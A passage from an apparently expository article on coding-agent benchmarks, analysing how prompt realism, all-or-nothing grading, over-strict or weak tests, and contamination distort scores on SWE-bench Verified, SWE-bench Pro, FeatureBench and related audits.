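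*SWE-Doctor* (2026) gives some evidence that diagnosis affects scores. The system writes tests that reproduce a bug in several ways and uses them to study the program as it runs. Across five models, it resolved on average 8.0 to 8.9 percentage points more of SWE-bench Pro than two rival agents. It also cost more to run, so better diagnosis may not explain all of the gain.

#### Issues and real requests

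Real issues differ from what people type to a coding agent. Kim and colleagues compared the tasks in Verified and Pro with 718 requests from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between programmers and agents. They sorted the content of each request into categories, such as the problem itself, the behaviour the user wants and the steps that reproduce a bug. Requests with just a problem statement, or with some incidental context added, made up 88% of the SWE-chat requests and 7% of the benchmark tasks. Users stated the desired behaviour in 5.4% of the SWE-chat bug reports, compared with 73.5% of those in the benchmarks.

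To measure the effect, the researchers made realistic versions of 381 benchmark tasks. One is a single sentence asking for a `skip-checks` option on Django's `runserver` command. The average resolved rate of seven models fell by 6.4 percentage points (9.1 on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests). The rankings also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth to second.

The drop came from missing information rather than casual wording. When Kim and colleagues changed the style but kept all the information, the scores of the four models they tested hardly moved on bug fixes and fell by a statistically insignificant 1.8 points on feature requests. Removing the incidental context, the software versions and the steps to reproduce a bug together lowered scores by only 1.8 points. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered them by another 8.0 points. For anyone who writes requests for an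 agent, one sentence about what should happen therefore helps more than a careful account of how to trigger the fault.

Kim and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmark scores overstate performance in real use. That is probably right, but the original tests still graded the shortened requests, so part of the drop may come from tests that check details the requests no longer specify. A real user could also answer a question or correct the agent, which the experiment didn't allow. The seven models didn't include the strongest ones available, which may be better at guessing what a user wants.

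If realism means resembling the requests people make to coding agents, test-derived tasks are less realistic than issues. The average request in SWE-chat has 1,427 characters, and the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are only moderately longer. FeatureBench's prompts are thousands of words long. Its tasks may be similar in size to real features, but very few people describe a feature to an agent in that much detail.

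### Why the scores are so different

Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 74.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but 11.0% of those in FeatureBench. The best result in the FeatureBench paper was 12.5%, from GPT-5.1-Codex. The project's web page, LiberCoders' *Feature-Oriented Agentic Coding Benchmark*, presents the gap as a sign that agents are "still far from stable real-world feature shipping".

Scores have risen since. By May 2026, according to the project's code repository, Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 46.7% of the 30 tasks in the Lite set and GPT-5.5 resolved 26.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 had resolved 20.0%. On *SWE-Nexus*, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in October 2026, at 37.8%. Newer models would probably do better on both benchmarks. The best scores on issue-based benchmarks were already above 95%.

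Unfamiliar projects don't explain the gap. FeatureBench and SWE-bench share eight projects, and on FeatureBench's tasks from those eight, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved only 5.2%. The size of the tasks is a more likely cause. Zhou and colleagues compare the averages:

| Average per task | SWE-bench | FeatureBench |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the prompt | 195 | 4,818 |
| Lines in the reference solution | 33 | 790 |
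| Files | 1.7 | 15.7 |
| Functions | 3 | 29 |
| Fail-to-pass tests | 9 | 63 |

Within FeatureBench, longer solutions were also associated with lower scores. The most common error in Claude Opus 4.5's failures was a reference to an undefined name. The researchers attribute this to models editing one file without updating the others that depend on it. They also found that models often guessed how a function in another file worked instead of opening the file. A model has few chances to make either mistake when a fix changes only one function.

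Whether a task is a bug fix or a feature request seems to matter less. On the original versions of the tasks that Kim and colleagues selected, the seven models resolved an average of 53% of the bug fixes and 41% of the feature requests. This 12-point difference is far smaller than the 63-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5's scores on the two benchmarks. It is also partly due to size, because the reference solutions averaged 82 lines for bug fixes and 187 for features.

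#### All-or-nothing grading

Another cause is the rule that every grading test must pass, which is much harder to satisfy when there are more tests. If a model passes each of n tests independently with probability p, its chance of resolving the task is

$$P(\text{resolved}) = p^n$$

If a model passes each test independently with probability p = 0.95, its chance of passing all 20 tests in a task is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The chance is 63% with the 9 fail-to-pass tests of an average SWE-bench task, and 4% with the 63 tests of an average FeatureBench task. The model is equally reliable on each test, but its score falls because the tasks have more tests.

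Real tests aren't independent, because dozens of them can pass or fail together depending on one function. On FeatureBench, Claude Opus 4.5 passed an average of 43.3% of each task's fail-to-pass tests. If those tests had been independent, it would have resolved almost none of the tasks, but it resolved 11.0%. The formula therefore exaggerates the effect, though the effect is still large. On the FeatureBench tasks from the Python library `packaging`, which average 294 tests each, GPT-5.1-Codex passed 93.5% of the fail-to-pass tests but resolved none of the tasks.

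The same pattern appears with newer models. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 pass rate on 30 Android tasks as 28.0% and its completion rate, which gives partial credit, as 82.2%. All-or-nothing grading can also make progress look more sudden. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, the share of tests passed on FeatureBench's Lite set with the OpenHands scaffold rose from 67.2% to 78.2%, while the resolved rate more than doubled.

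By a rough calculation, all-or-nothing grading explains at most about half of the original gap between Claude Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench. The model resolved 74.4% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and resolving a task requires passing all its tests, so its average share of tests passed there was at least 74.4%. On FeatureBench that share was 43.3%. Partial credit would therefore still leave a gap of at least 31 points, compared with 63 under all-or-nothing grading. The remaining gap comes from the work itself and from how well the prompt explains it.

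Partial credit isn't automatically fairer. One patch for FlowFuse, a tool for managing connected devices, passed 128 of 141 tests in *SWE-Nexus* and earned a partial score of 91.6%. It failed the other 13 because it got some behaviour wrong or left it out, such as default settings and the format of certain messages. A user might not accept that patch, but a programmer could probably finish it quickly. Models can also rank differently by partial score than by number of tasks resolved. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved the most tasks, while GPT-5.5 had the highest partial score, 59.7% against 51.3%. A benchmark with many tests per task should report both measures.

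The table below compares the two kinds of benchmark.

| | Issue-based | Test-derived |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the task | A past problem report or code change | Tests in a working project |
| What the model usually reads | An issue, sometimes with added requirements | A description based on the tests and the original code |
| Typical work | Finding and fixing a fault, or adding a small feature | Writing missing functions or a whole feature |
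| Tasks per usable project | About 10 in *SWE-rebench V2* | About 160 in FeatureBench, 240 in SWE-Flow |
| Control over difficulty | Select from past changes | Remove more code or merge tasks |
| Contamination | The fix is usually public | The removed code is usually public |
| What it tends to miss | Features spread over many changes | Diagnosis, and behaviour without tests |
| Best recent scores | 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, 99.4% on the revised SWE-bench Pro | 46.7% on FeatureBench Lite, 37.8% on *SWE-Nexus* |

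## When do tests reject correct code?

Weak tests are easier to expose than overly strict ones. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, a single wrong program that passes proves a test weak, but a program that fails may be wrong or may be correct and unfairly rejected. Someone has to compare the program with a prose description to tell which. Since early 2026, engineers and language models have made that comparison for thousands of benchmark tasks.

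### Narrow and wide tests

OpenAI divides unfair tests into two main groups. Narrow tests enforce one way of writing the solution, and wide tests check functionality that the task description leaves out.

The hidden tests for the task pylint-4551 can reject correct code because they import a function that the issue doesn't mention. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, comes with a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, and wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The contributor who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. If a model puts the same logic in a function with a different name, Python stops at the import line and runs none of the tests in that file, so the task fails even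 if the diagrams are right. SWE-bench's builders had tried to filter out tasks with invented names, and three reviewers had screened every task in SWE-bench Verified, but this task passed both checks.

The task sympy-18199 has wide tests, meaning that they check behavior its prompt doesn't describe. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that it misses the answer 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include 0, because 0⁵ and 289 both leave no remainder when divided by 17. The pull request fixed this fault and two other issues with the same function. Its tests cover all three, but the prompt describes only the missing zero. Models often fix that correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

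A model might guess the name `get_annotation`, since it's a natural one for the function. But a programmer who read a report about a missing zero would be unlikely to add support for composite values of p, which the pull request also did. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro later in the year, it renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The second new name makes sense, because the SymPy tests are good tests of three fixes and would be fair if the prompt described all three.

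A narrow test can also concern the program's output rather than its internal design. For example, one test requires a Django date widget to return exactly "0-0-0" (django-16667). Aggarwal and Hu give another example from Django, in which a user wanted the HTML length limit restored on the login form's username field. The test requires the program to store the limit as the integer 255. Some models stored it as the text "255", as Django does elsewhere, and failed even though the resulting web page was identical.

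Sometimes the test contradicts the issue. In pylint-4661, a user asked Pylint to stop storing data in its own folder in the home directory and to follow a common standard, which the user said puts such data under `~/.local/share/`. The test accepts only the folder for temporary cached files. None of the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed it.

#### Which unstated requirements are fair?

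*Relic* (2026) argues that hidden test cases are fair but hidden requirements are not. If the description asks for a program that reads all valid JSON files, a benchmark can fairly test it on a JSON file the model has never seen. If the description asks for JSON and CSV support, a test on YAML adds a requirement. Similarly, a request to write errors to a log doesn't justify a test that accepts only one exact message.

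A requirement can be fair without appearing in the description. *TestJack* notes that task writers routinely leave out what they expect any reader to infer, and that this does no harm when writer and reader share the same background. The existing code supplies much of that background. *FeatureArc* examined the first unmet expectation in each of 60 failed stages of its tasks. The specifications stated 34 of these expectations outright, 12 more followed from the specifications, and the other 14 followed from the code the agent started with. By this check, the agents were responsible for the failures, though the check covered only the first failure in each stage.

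A test is hard to classify when a programmer could infer the detail it checks but might reasonably choose another. Auditors who classify these tests differently get different counts from the same benchmark.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limitations of the models or flaws in the benchmark. It ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem an engineer reported.

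The engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were too narrow in 49 tasks (35.5%) and too wide in 26 (18.8%), and another 7 (5.1%) had other problems. OpenAI judged the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or programmer.

OpenAI audited tasks that o3 had trouble with, and unfair tests are overrepresented among those because they cause failures. The 59.4% therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are about 16% of all 500. That is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't examine the other 362 in this audit, and some of those may have unfair tests that o3 happened to satisfy.

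If no model could solve the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which would explain why progress had stalled just below that. But four months later Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so it must have passed about 60 of the 82. Either many of the flaws were less serious than the engineers thought, or the model had information that was missing from the descriptions.

### How can a model score 80% when 30% of tasks are broken?

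OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. In July it published a similar audit of Pro's 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation.

For this audit, an automatic filter used the prompts, the tests and models' attempts to pick out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents explored each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the result as about 30%.

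Both figures could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed. The engineers' figure could also be too high. They were reviewing tasks already flagged as suspect and could consult the pipeline's analysis after forming their own view, which may have made them more likely to find fault. The two reviews agreed fairly well on what was wrong, and the engineers' judgements overlapped with the pipeline's categories in 74% of cases.

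The best model had by then solved 80.3% of these tasks, or about 587. But if the engineers were right and nobody could solve a broken task, the highest possible score would be 65.9%. With the pipeline's lower count of broken tasks, it would be 72.6%.

The audit's "broken" tasks include some that are too easy, which partly explains how the best model could pass broken tasks. Besides strict tests and underspecified prompts, the audit counted misleading prompts and tests with low coverage, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main flaw for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the pipeline chose it for 4.1% (about 30). Even without those tasks, the best model must have passed at least 36 of the tasks that the engineers considered broken, or 26 by the pipeline's count.

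An unfair test rejects only some correct solutions. For example, a model that leaves out the full stops can still pass the initials test. Suppose a model solves 95% of the sound tasks in a benchmark where 30% are broken. It then needs to pass only 46% of the broken ones to score 80.3% overall. Some of those passes will be lucky guesses, some will come from weak tests, and some may come from having seen the code before.

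*CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark of code generation tasks, shows that wrongly rejecting correct code and wrongly accepting incorrect code can nearly cancel out in the overall score. Its audit found 28 tasks whose tests required behaviour that the description didn't state and 59 whose tests were too weak. When the researchers graded the same programs before and after repairing the tasks, the share that passed rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, although some models' scores rose and others fell.

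### Using language models to find strict tests

Using six engineers per task to find unfair tests is expensive. Aggarwal and Hu instead used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, for $94 in total. Each model read a task's description and its tests, but not the project's code or the reference solution. It then answered the question described earlier: if competent developers each wrote a correct fix without seeing the tests or the reference solution, would every fix pass?

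Under the instructions, the judge lists everything the tests require and marks each item as settled by the description, settled by convention or existing code, or open. For every open item, the judge must describe a reasonable fix that would fail the tests. A fix that repairs only the exact example in the issue and leaves the same bug in closely related inputs doesn't count as reasonable. The judge then gives the task a score from 1 to 4. The examples in the table come from the instructions.

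| Score | What the tests require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the description states | A user reports that clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test checks that the cleared queue is empty. |
| 2 | Only what a careful reader would also infer | A user reports that a function rounds 2.5 wrongly, and the test also tries −2.5. |
| 3 | One visible result where several would be reasonable | A user wants a clear error for an unknown file format, and the test requires one exact message. |
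| 4 | Details of how the original fix works | Saving a name with an emoji crashes, and the test calls a private function and expects it to return "?". |

A score of 3 or 4 means at least one reasonable fix would fail. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task as over-specified only when both judges gave it at least a 3.

#### How accurate are the judges?

To check the judges, Aggarwal and Hu collected 344 tasks whose tests were already known to be over-specified or fair. The over-specified group had 112 tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified because all three reviewers thought the tests might reject valid fixes, and 75 SWE-bench Pro tasks that another team had repaired for the same fault. The fair group had 157 tasks from Verified whose tests all three reviewers had approved, and which at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved with noticeably different code. Aggarwal and Hu used 138 tasks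 to develop their instructions and kept the other 206 for the final check.

On those 206 tasks, the two judges together flagged 89% of the over-specified ones and 4% of the fair ones. They caught 97% of the over-specified tasks from the original SWE-bench but only 78% of those from Pro. Pro's longer descriptions include many more details, which makes the few missing ones harder to notice.

Requiring both judges to agree did not improve on Claude Opus 5.5 alone, which had the same rates as the pair, 89% and 4%. It did clearly improve on GPT-6.1 Sol alone, which flagged 18% of the fair tasks.

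These are also clear cases, and accuracy on borderline ones is unknown. The four mistakes on fair tasks are debatable. In each, both judges had identified a real choice that the tests forced, such as the order of a list, but nearly every submission made the expected choice anyway.

#### How common are strict tests?

The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%). Serious cases were also more common among Pro's flagged tasks, 45% of which received a 4 from both judges, compared with 33% in Verified. Pro's writers had added requirements and function names to prevent this problem, so the figures suggest that these additions were often incomplete.

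The error rates allow a rough correction. If a share *f* of tasks gets flagged, and the judges flag a share *d* of over-specified tasks and a share *e* of fair ones, the true share is

$$p = \frac{f - e}{d - e}$$

This gives about 21% for Verified, using the detection rate for SWE-bench tasks. It gives about 42% for Pro, because the judges missed more of Pro's over-specified tasks. The Pro figure is uncertain because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks that they knew to be fair, so they could measure false flags only on Verified. But the difference between the two benchmarks is probably at least as large as in the raw figures.

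The 35% is close to the 34.1% of Pro's tasks that OpenAI's engineers found broken, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI also counted weak tests. Aggarwal and Hu didn't, but they used a lower threshold for calling a test too strict. Their judges flag a task if a single assertion would reject a reasonable fix, even when most developers would have written something that passes. Flagged tasks are therefore often solvable, so the figure doesn't mean that 35% of SWE-bench Pro is impossible.

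Coding agents did much worse on the flagged tasks. The top 30 submissions to Verified resolved 31% of them on average, compared with 88% of the others. Flagged tasks also tend to be harder, but this explains only part of the gap, as the averages below show when tasks are grouped by OpenAI's estimates of how long each fix would take a programmer.

| Estimated time | Tasks | Flagged | Flagged tasks resolved | Unflagged tasks resolved |
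|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 58% | 16% | 68% |

More than half of the longest tasks are flagged, so anyone who compares strong models on the hardest part of Verified is relying on the tasks with the least trustworthy tests.

### Loosening the tests

A low resolved rate doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct, since the judges may have flagged tasks because of some other feature that hard tasks share. To check, Aggarwal and Hu loosened the flagged tests and reran old patches. From the patches published by the top 30 submissions, they kept the 2,186, across 108 flagged tasks, that had failed a fail-to-pass test without breaking any pass-to-pass test.

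Claude Opus 5.5 was then instructed to edit the tests for each task, loosening only what the description left open, for example by replacing an exact message with a check on the type of error. It could refuse if it thought the tests were fair, and did so for 15 tasks. An edited test suite counted only if it still failed on the unfixed code and accepted the reference solution and the patches that had passed before. Claude produced acceptable edits for the other 93 tasks.

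Of the 2,186 failed patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests. The researchers counted every patch from the 15 refused tasks as a failure. In pylint-4661, the edited test accepted any full path that named Pylint and avoided the old location, and all 30 patches passed.

But more programs will pass looser tests whether or not the original tests were unfair. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. They told Claude that these tests were fine but that it had to loosen one requirement anyway.

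| | Both judges flagged the task | Neither judge flagged it, forced loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with suitable failed patches | 108 | 79 |
| Failed patches | 2,186 | 417 |
| Patches that passed the loosened tests | 1,331 (61%) | 120 (29%) |
| Tasks where at least one patch passed | 86 | 19 |

The 29% greatly affects how the 61% should be interpreted. Five tasks supplied 96 of the 120 passing patches in the second group, and Aggarwal and Hu read a sample of patches from each task. In four of the five, the sampled patches fixed the reported case but missed a related case that the original test had covered, so forced loosening had mostly let wrong code through.

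Some of the 1,331 patches are probably wrong for the same reason. The edited test for pylint-4661 would accept a program that kept its data in `/tmp/pylint`, which nobody had asked for. Subtracting the second group's rate from the 61% for flagged tasks leaves 32%. Without the five unusual tasks, the second group's rate was only 8%, and subtracting that leaves 53%. Neither subtraction is rigorous, because loosening the tests may not admit wrong code equally often in both groups. Still, a more cautious estimate than 61% is that a third to a half of the failed patches on flagged tasks were correct.

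The share of tasks with at least one passing patch is stronger evidence, because a few tasks with many patches can't dominate it. At least one patch passed in 80% of the flagged tasks, compared with 24% of the others. When the researchers let Claude refuse in both groups without showing it the judges' findings, it loosened tests in 82 of the 108 flagged tasks and refused all 79 of the others. This evidence is partly circular, because the same model had been one of the judges.

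If every patch that passed had counted, each of the 30 submissions would have gained between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points, and 28 would have changed rank. The two submissions tied for first would have dropped to third and fourth. These are upper limits, for the reasons above. Ranks could also change easily because only 43 tasks separated the first submission from the thirtieth.

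### Names that nobody mentioned

A program can find the simplest strict tests, the ones that depend on an unstated name, without using a language model. For *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) built one that reads test code in five programming languages without running it. It lists every name, file path and exact text the tests rely on, and classifies each by whether the model could have known it. On code that Ding had set aside for checking, 89.2% of its findings were right, and it found 92.9% of the cases it should have.

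Ding applied the program to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark whose tasks build on one another in chains. Of its 98 graded milestones, 25 had a test that depended on a name or path the model hadn't received and couldn't infer. This count leaves out tests that depend on exact messages or return values, such as the one that requires "0-0-0".

Missing names cause the most trouble in compiled languages. If a test uses a name that doesn't exist, the compiler stops, and every test in the same build unit (the code compiled together) fails. In 35 published runs, units with an unstated name failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one.

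That comparison alone can't show that the names caused the failures, since the affected units may also have been harder. Ding therefore also removed a single hidden name from the reference solution in each of 128 cases. In 126 of them, the unit's tests no longer compiled, so an otherwise correct solution failed completely.

When Ding removed the suspect tests, scores shifted within individual projects, but the order of the leaderboard hardly changed. Aggarwal and Hu did find reshuffling, but they changed the scores differently, by giving credit for patches that passed looser tests, and the gaps on their leaderboard were very small. If an unfair test hurts every model about equally, it lowers their scores without changing their ranking.

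### Descriptions written by language models

Ding also audited four other benchmarks and found that the problem seems to depend on how their builders wrote the descriptions. A third or more of the tasks had an unstated detail in benchmarks that use release notes or summaries by language models, but almost none did in benchmarks whose builders had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. Five benchmarks are too few to be sure, but the pattern is plausible because release notes and summaries describe what changed and don't need to name every helper function.

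Test-derived tasks may have the same problem, since most of them have descriptions written by language models, but the risk varies. SWE-Flow's stubs and FeatureBench's lists of functions give the model the names that the tests call, so it should rarely fail for the same reason as in pylint-4551. However, neither method guarantees that the description includes every exact message, default value or ordering that the tests check.

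Large tasks also have more tests, and one unfair test is enough to fail a task. If 1% of tests, scattered at random, required a detail the task description doesn't state, about 9% of tasks with 9 fail-to-pass tests (the SWE-bench average) would contain at least one such test. For tasks with 63 tests (the FeatureBench average), the figure would be 47% (1 − 0.99⁶³). Unfair tests probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower both figures, but the description of a large test-derived task still has to be more complete than that of a small bug fix.

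*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* screened its descriptions for this fault. Three language models from different companies read each description alongside the original code and the hidden tests, and judged whether it gave a competent engineer enough information to pass the tests. In the first round, all three approved 74.6% of the descriptions. GPT-5.6 rejected about twice as many as GLM-5.2 (21.5% against 10.6%), so a benchmark screened by only one model would depend heavily on which model its builders chose.

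All three reviewers approved every description in the final benchmark. But they could see the tests, and a description can look sufficient to a reader who already knows what it has to mean. The builders acknowledge that, for this reason, their descriptions and tests aren't independent.

### Contamination and unstated details

A model that passes a test for an unstated detail must have guessed the detail, worked it out from the surrounding code or remembered it from training. Contamination therefore particularly helps a model on over-specified tasks, where memory may be the only reliable way to pass. On a fair task, a good programmer can work out everything the tests require without remembering the project.

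In the task django-14725, for example, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 added the parameter and solved the task. According to OpenAI, the model's written reasoning included information from Django's release notes, and it placed the introduction of `edit_only` in about version 4.1 or 4.2 (it was 4.1). GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks in Verified, and that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training.

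The model could have done this without seeing SWE-bench, because Django's release notes are public. A programmer using Django today would want a model to know them. But the task is set before `edit_only` existed, so a model can score higher by knowing what the project's developers did later. Keeping benchmark files out of the training data wouldn't prevent this, because the same names appear in the project's later code and documentation.

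Contamination probably explains more of the high scores on Verified than on Pro. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of it in Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Ding found that tests that rely on unstated names favour agents that reproduce the original project's names, however they are able to do so.

Memorization also makes unfair tests harder to find. OpenAI's audit of Verified began with the tasks that o3 often failed, so it would have missed an unfair task whose hidden names o3 remembered. Aggarwal and Hu treated a task as fair partly because nearly all the top submissions had solved it, which could also happen if all the models had seen the same code. As models remember more of a public benchmark, audits that start from failures will find fewer of its unfair tests.

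## When do tests accept wrong code?

A test suite checks only some inputs, so a program can pass it and still go wrong on others. Researchers who built automatic bug-fixing programs met this problem long before language models. They call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" only if it does what the software is supposed to do. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) cite two early results. One team checked 84 plausible patches by hand and found only 11 correct. Another found that most plausible patches amounted to deleting the feature that contained the bug. Deleting a feature stops it from crashing, and the tests pass if none of them checks that the feature still works.

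*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding tests can only shrink the set of accepted programs, because any program that passes the larger suite also passes the smaller one. But the programs that only the larger suite rejects may be wrong, or they may be correct and differ from what the new tests expect.

### Running a line without checking it

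Programmers often judge a test suite by its coverage. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and charges $5 otherwise. A programmer writes this function:

```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    fee = 5
    if total > 50:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

The comparison should be `>=`. As written, the function charges $5 to deliver an order of exactly $50, when delivery should be free. The table shows which tests find the bug, and its line counts include only the four lines inside the function.

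| Tests | Lines run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `delivery_fee(80) == 0` | 4 of 4 | passes |
| `delivery_fee(80) == 0` and `delivery_fee(20) == 5` | 4 of 4 | passes |
| `delivery_fee(50) >= 0` | 3 of 4 | passes |
| `delivery_fee(50) == 0` | 3 of 4 | fails |

The test on $80 runs every line and misses the bug. Adding the test on $20 gives full branch coverage, because both outcomes of the `if` now run, but the two tests still miss the bug. The test `delivery_fee(50) >= 0` uses the one amount that the function gets wrong, but it passes because it checks only that the fee isn't negative. The only test that finds the bug runs fewer lines than the test on $80. Low coverage is still a useful warning that the tests may miss bugs, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that they will catch them.

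### More inputs for HumanEval

A simple way to strengthen tests is to try many more inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which does this for HumanEval. A language model writes some inputs for each function, and a program then makes small changes to them, such as removing or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus discards inputs that the function isn't meant to handle and runs the reference solution on the rest to get the expected outputs.

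The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) reports an 81-fold increase in tests. According to *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), another survey, the new tests lowered the scores of 14 models by up to 15%. Most of the extra tests were redundant, since a version with 47 times fewer tests was about as effective.

This method suits HumanEval's short functions, where the reference solution usually gives the only right answer. In a large project, someone also has to choose which function to test and set up whatever it needs, and several results may be acceptable.

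### Extra tests for SWE-bench

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench. The model read the issue and the original tests, picked the files, functions and lines where new tests belonged, and wrote them. The researchers then ran the new tests on the reference solution and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

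For example, one issue in seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts, was a request for a curve-fitting tool to handle missing values in its x and y data. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths. The patch passes the original test, in which both values are missing from the same rows, but fails a new test in which only an x value is missing. The new test is fair because the request was to handle missing data, and the patch raises an error instead.

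Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and added more tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks, 92 (16%) failed the new tests. The researchers also found that SWE-bench, which reads test results from a printed log, sometimes misread a line of description as the name of a test. Fixing this exposed 79 more wrongly accepted patches in Verified. The corrections left the two leading agents tied at 53.6%, down from 55.0% and 54.2%.

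The 26 tasks are probably an undercount, because the method detects a weak test suite only if GPT-4o writes a test that an existing patch fails.

### Different from the reference, or wrong?

Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches from three agents, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They first ran each project's full test suite, which SWE-bench doesn't do. This step alone caught 68 patches (7.8%) that had broken something that used to work and failed a test the reference solution passed.

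To look for subtler errors, the researchers built PatchDiff, which searches for tests that give different results on an agent's patch and on the reference solution:

1. It runs the project's tests and traces their calls to find functions that the patch could affect, then selects up to ten of them.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, compares the two versions of the code and writes tests intended to pass on one and fail on the other.
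3. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions and discards flaky ones.

It found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The researchers examined 77 of those 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy. A user had reported that, with automatic evaluation off, creating a point with real coordinates crashed with an error about imaginary numbers. The reference solution corrects the faulty check for imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, which stops the crash but also allows points with imaginary coordinates.

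In one matplotlib case, it's unclear whether the agent's patch is wrong. Saving a figure crashed because Python couldn't save the figure's canvas, the object that displays it. When the figure is loaded again, the canvas is empty with the agent's patch but still accessible with the reference solution, and the issue doesn't specify either behaviour.

Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the 877 patches were wrong, which would have raised the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct, and if they were all wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%. Much of this uncertainty comes from the issues, so further testing can't remove it.

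Differences from the reference are still worth investigating. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier study of Java bug fixes in which generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that researchers had labelled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of the flagged patches had been mislabelled and the other six were false alarms.

### Using wrong patches to find missing tests

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on UTBoost, looked for gaps in the tests by having GPT-5 write plausible wrong patches and then tests to reject them. In the delivery example, changing `>=` to `>` in a correct function would produce such a patch. It would pass every test in the table except `delivery_fee(50) == 0`, so a test suite that accepted it would need a test at exactly $50.

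SWE-ABS extends the original tests in two stages. In the first, GPT-5 writes extra tests from the issue, the original tests and the reference solution, and loosens any that depend on incidental details of that solution. It then adds tests to cover any lines connected to the change that haven't yet been run. In the second stage, GPT-5 alters the reference solution in ways that still pass the original tests. Language models vote on whether each altered version is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference. If a version that behaves differently passes the new tests, SWE-ABS writes another test to reject it. If an equivalent version fails, SWE-ABS loosens the test responsible.

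| Tests added | Tasks where a previously accepted patch now fails | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Also tests for lines not yet run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Also tests that reject wrong patches | 251 | 14.6 points |

Covering more lines affected only eight more tasks, while the wrong patches affected another 53. This fits the delivery example, where the useful test targeted a likely mistake.

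The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. All 30 submissions changed rank. The leader, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. The old and new ranks still had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean no change. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, scores fell by 16.5 points on average, so harder tasks don't necessarily have stronger tests.

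#### Were the rejected patches really wrong?

Yu and colleagues describe all the rejected patches as incorrect, but their evidence for this is limited. They read the new tests for all 500 tasks, found that 53 tasks had tests tied to the reference solution, and corrected those tests before calculating the results above. Leaving those 53 tasks unchanged gives a more cautious figure of 1,683 rejected patches (15.2%), and 25 submissions change rank.

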